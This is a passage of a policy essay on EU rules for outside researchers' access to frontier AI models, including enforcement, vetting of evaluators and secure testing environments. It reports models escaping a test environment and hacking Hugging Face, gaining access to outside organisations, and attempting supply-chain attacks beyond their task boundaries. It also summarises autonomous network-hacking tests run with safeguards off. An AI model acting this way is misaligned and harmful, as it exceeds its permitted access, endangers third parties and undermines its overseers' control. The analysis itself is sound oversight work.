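Before 2 August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies to offer access voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said at the time that from August, "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

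The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, the monitoring of how people use models, and external evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The AI Office can therefore find out how providers use outside evaluators, even if researchers cannot.

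OpenAI and Anthropic drew particular attention because of incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises.

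On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research activities, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during internal testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

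These cases concern how the two companies contained their own models. They will not settle whether a provider may refuse researchers access, but they may show how far the Commission is willing to use its powers of access.

### Standards for evaluators

The AI Office has begun to define who counts as a good evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The invitation to that meeting, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) of 12 June, focused on evaluators whom providers engage. In October the AI Office published a report on the meeting, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial independence. This resembles the accreditation that Soder and Oueslati had asked for and has the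 same limit, since the provider still chooses the evaluator. But the scores could make it harder for a provider to justify choosing a weak evaluator over a strong one.

A second *Call for participants* from the European Commission, dated 27 November, covers deeper access. It announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on who should grade such evaluators, what they should be free to publish, and on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their reports. It did not ask for advice on whether a provider should have to admit evaluators it has not chosen.

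## Would a legal right to access reveal more, and what would it cost?

A legal right of access would be most useful if researchers not chosen by the provider found problems that everyone else misses. There is little direct evidence of this for the most advanced models, but more from online platforms, where outside research has a longer history and the EU has tried to enforce a right of access.

### What outsiders find

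Providers already give some outside researchers access on their own terms. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic's equivalent offered free credits for research on AI safety. Google had a program for academics. The companies chose the recipients, and the credits paid for models that any customer could use.

Companies can also end voluntary programmes. In 2021, Twitter let approved academics collect 10 million posts a month. The company, now called X, ended that programme in 2023 and directed researchers to paid plans costing up to $5,000 a month, as Burnat and Davidson recount. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used for tracking public posts, in August 2024. An AI provider could also withdraw access, although signatories of the Code have committed to some free access under Measure 3.5.

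Specialist testers have published more revealing results than credits alone would allow. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for hacking skills, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model succeeded on 39% of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none of those rated "elite". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same model could break into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. The tests measure different skills, and someone who read only one set of results would get a misleading idea of the model, which is a good reason to have several evaluators.

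However, neither result seems to have surprised OpenAI. Before releasing Astra, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The outside tests made OpenAI's assessment more credible but did not uncover a danger that OpenAI had overlooked.

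Tests of how Astra carries out tasks provide a better candidate for such a discovery. OpenAI had praised the model for respecting the boundaries of its tasks, but Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that it exceeded them in independent tests. A supply chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on, so this would be a serious failing. However, Gooding writes for Socket, a company that sells protection against such attacks, and the tests do not establish that OpenAI was unaware of the behaviour.

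Outsiders have a longer record of finding discrimination. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies that found bias in Rotterdam's system for detecting welfare fraud, in commercial face recognition and in ChatGPT. They note that independent auditors usually have little access to the data or the model. Such research would gain more from free queries and a safe harbour than from a right to inspect a model's parameters.

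Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also make protection for researchers one of their main proposals. They want AI companies to follow the practice in software security, where outsiders report flaws through established channels. They call for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a legal safe harbour, and a way to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Outsiders are well placed to use the last of these, because a university group can try the same attack on five companies' models and tell all of them, while a provider mostly tests its own models and has little reason to warn its rivals.

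Some questions require more than an ordinary account. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Hartmann and colleagues adopt that conclusion, as do Burnat and Davidson. Better safeguards also hide more of what the newest models can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

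OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. This is a sensible precaution, but a researcher who spends weeks trying to get round the safeguards could easily end up in that group. The researcher would then be studying a more cautious model than the public uses, perhaps without knowing it. A safe harbour that only prevents account closures would not solve this.

### What has happened under Article 40

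The DSA's route for vetted researchers has produced very little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that week that no researcher had yet obtained data, but that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

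Four months later, regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises her September talk, in which she said that regulators examined applications very closely, often over several rounds. The system had by then been open for almost eleven months, longer than the 33 weeks that a request can take when a platform contests every step.

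The platforms did not cause this delay, because they become involved only after a regulator sends them a request, and their objections are still to come. In Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their EU base, they can also appeal against a request under the country's broadcasting law, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's unsuccessful application to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 because they had failed five of the seven criteria. One was proof that they were university researchers. They worked full time at two Dutch universities, but their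 documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Two members of the team already had experience of the procedure from a pilot. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame for the rejection and say that they applied before the regulators had published important guidance. They advise others to treat an application as a legal case brought by a whole university, with help from its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. Few researchers can call on all of these people. The rejection did arrive within the legal deadline and with reasons, which is more than the Code guarantees to researchers turned away by an AI provider.

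The separate right to public data, in paragraph 12, has applied since 2023 and shows how a reluctant company can limit access. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence in the decision. For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part time, and it sometimes asked applicants for more detail on one point before rejecting them on another.

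In the X case, the Commission interpreted the law to mean that access to public data must be free, that researchers need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that a platform's terms of use may not forbid qualified researchers to collect public data automatically. X had read the law much more narrowly. No voluntary programme gives researchers rulings they can cite when another company refuses them access.

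But the remedy has been slow. The Commission issued its preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and did not accept the company's compliance plan until July 2026. X then had another six months to carry it out, by the end of which researchers will have waited more than three years for access they were already legally entitled to. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient.

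Other cases are still open. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since settled other charges from the same case, on reporting illegal content and appealing against removals. The findings on researcher access remained unresolved on 30 November 2026 (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency, as the law firm Matheson notes, and the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress.

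A company's willingness to give access seems to matter at least as much as the law. Bruns reported in March 2026 that X had rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications while TikTok had approved about three quarters, although both have the same legal duty. But a high approval rate doesn't always mean good access. The Commission still found fault with TikTok's access, and Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". An AI provider could likewise approve every applicant and then give them a slow connection, an old version of the model or too few queries to finish their studies.

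The DSA's record is a reason not to copy its procedure unchanged for AI models. A legal duty would need a regulator with enough staff to decide quickly and a penalty that takes effect before the model is obsolete. Providers' own programmes would not necessarily do better. X's treatment of researchers shows the risk of letting a company select the applicants when it dislikes the research, and Measure 3.5 also leaves the selection to the provider.

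### Could researchers handle a dangerous model safely?

Researchers would learn most about a model's dangers from the version that is most dangerous to share. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The institute built a simulated company network, reviewed its security and chose not to plant a way in. The models had to find and exploit a route without human help.

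GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI network, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

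No security team defended against the model in the test, and a mistake in the setup gave it a head start, so it might do worse against a real company. Even so, a criminal with access to the unprotected version could try many companies. One careless or dishonest researcher, or one stolen password, would be enough to give a criminal that access.

The same test also shows that a provider can let outsiders use a model without its safeguards, since AISI could not have switched off OpenAI's safeguards without the company's help. This weakens the claim that nobody outside the company can be trusted with such a model. It does not prove that an ordinary university department could use one safely, because AISI is a government organisation that has studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

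Burnat and Davidson propose secure environments and graduated levels of trust for platform data, and argue that the obstacles are institutional rather than technical. That is less true of AI models. A secure environment for platform data has to stop records from leaving, but one for a helpful-only model also has to stop researchers from using the model against people outside, or from leaving with a working attack or instructions for making a weapon. If the model can act on its own, the environment must contain it too. OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test environment in 2026, so a university should not assume that its computer centre would do better.

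Access could therefore depend on what might go wrong. The table sets out one way to do this.

| Access | What could leak | Where researchers could work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | little that customers cannot already obtain | at their own university, with a safe harbour | free queries |
| Probabilities and written reasoning | material that could help a rival imitate the model | at their own university, with query limits and a confidentiality agreement | queries and some engineering |
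| Helpful-only version | attack methods or weapons advice | in an isolated environment, with logs and checks on what leaves | security staff and supervision |
| Parameters | the model itself | on the provider's computers, through a controlled connection | specialised chips and the provider's engineers |

Choosing who runs the secure environment means trading off security against independence. If the provider hosts it, the parameters stay where they are and thieves gain no new target. But the provider could monitor a study critical of it while the work is under way, and under the Code it may analyse researchers' test runs to assess systemic risk. If a public body hosted the model instead, researchers would have more privacy, but there would be a second copy of the parameters to steal.

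A compromise would be to leave the model on the provider's machines and have researchers connect from a room that a public body controls. That body would check identities, keep the logs and inspect anything the researchers wanted to take away. The provider would see how much computing the researchers used, but encryption or a contractual ban could keep it from reading their prompts. The ban would be easier to arrange but harder to verify. The AI Office or a national institute like AISI could run such a room, if it had the staff.

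### Would access expose trade secrets?

Companies have made this objection to the DSA too, and their conduct weakened it. Weller pointed out that platforms told the EU their data was too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling such data to paying customers. Burnat and Davidson found the same pattern at the end of 2024. X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta all gave commercial partners access that the pair rated "extensive", while researchers faced fees, limits or case-by-case approval.

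The objection is weak for a released model, since a competitor can buy the same access under another name. It becomes stronger as researchers see more. A rival can learn from a model's written reasoning how to train its own model to reason, and the model's parameters are the product of all the money spent on training. Internal documents could reveal which data and methods worked, including methods the provider has not yet used in a product.

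With a helpful-only version, the main danger is misuse rather than competition. Researchers who use it through a text window see what the model can do, which may embarrass the provider or alarm its customers, but not how the company built it. A provider that refused this access to protect trade secrets would have to explain which secrets the model's answers reveal.

Confidentiality agreements and a ban on working for competitors would reduce the risk at the deeper levels, but they would also make it harder to publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi raise this problem for platform data, where other scientists cannot check the findings if only the original team may see the evidence. With models, a second vetted team could repeat the experiment in the same secure room if the provider had kept the version the first team used.

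### Who would pay, and who would do the research?

Simple tests are cheap. AISI's quickest run cost $50, so twelve at that price would cost $600, although slower runs may cost more. An academic could pay for that with the credits OpenAI offered in 2025. A provider earning billions could give hundreds of research groups free queries at negligible expense, and the decision against X is a precedent for making access to a public product free.

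Most of the cost is staff time. AISI had to design a realistic network and review its defences before it could do a $50 run. For deeper access, the provider's engineers would have to explain unfamiliar software, and the provider could not use its chips for other work while researchers retrained a copy of the model on them. There are no good public estimates of the cost per project. A law could limit the burden by capping the number of deep-access projects each year, as long as the provider did not choose which ones to admit.

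Someone must also pay for the vetting. Goanta and Iamnitchi say that national authorities face "considerable resource limitations", and that weak applications delay everyone in the queue. Universities also pay when their lawyers and security officers work on an application that fails. A levy on providers could cover the regulator's expenses, but it would not give a small university the staff it needs to apply. GESIS has begun to advise applicants under the DSA, and a similar shared service might suit AI research.

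It is hard to say how many qualified researchers would apply. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* reports that 116 researchers answered an Irish survey in spring 2025 about their plans and needs under Article 40. About a year later, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications. Those numbers suggest steady but limited interest, and they include social scientists as well as computer scientists. Far fewer people know how to test a model for biological or cyber risks, and many of the best already work for providers or under contract to them.

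This shortage is more severe for deeper levels of access. Thousands of academics could run a competent study of bias or medical advice with a released model. Perhaps a few dozen European groups could make good use of a helpful-only version or a model's parameters, though nobody has counted them. One specialised authority could manage to vet so few groups. Dividing the work among 27 media and consumer regulators would be odd, because most of them have never had to judge whether a laboratory can safely contain a model that can hack.
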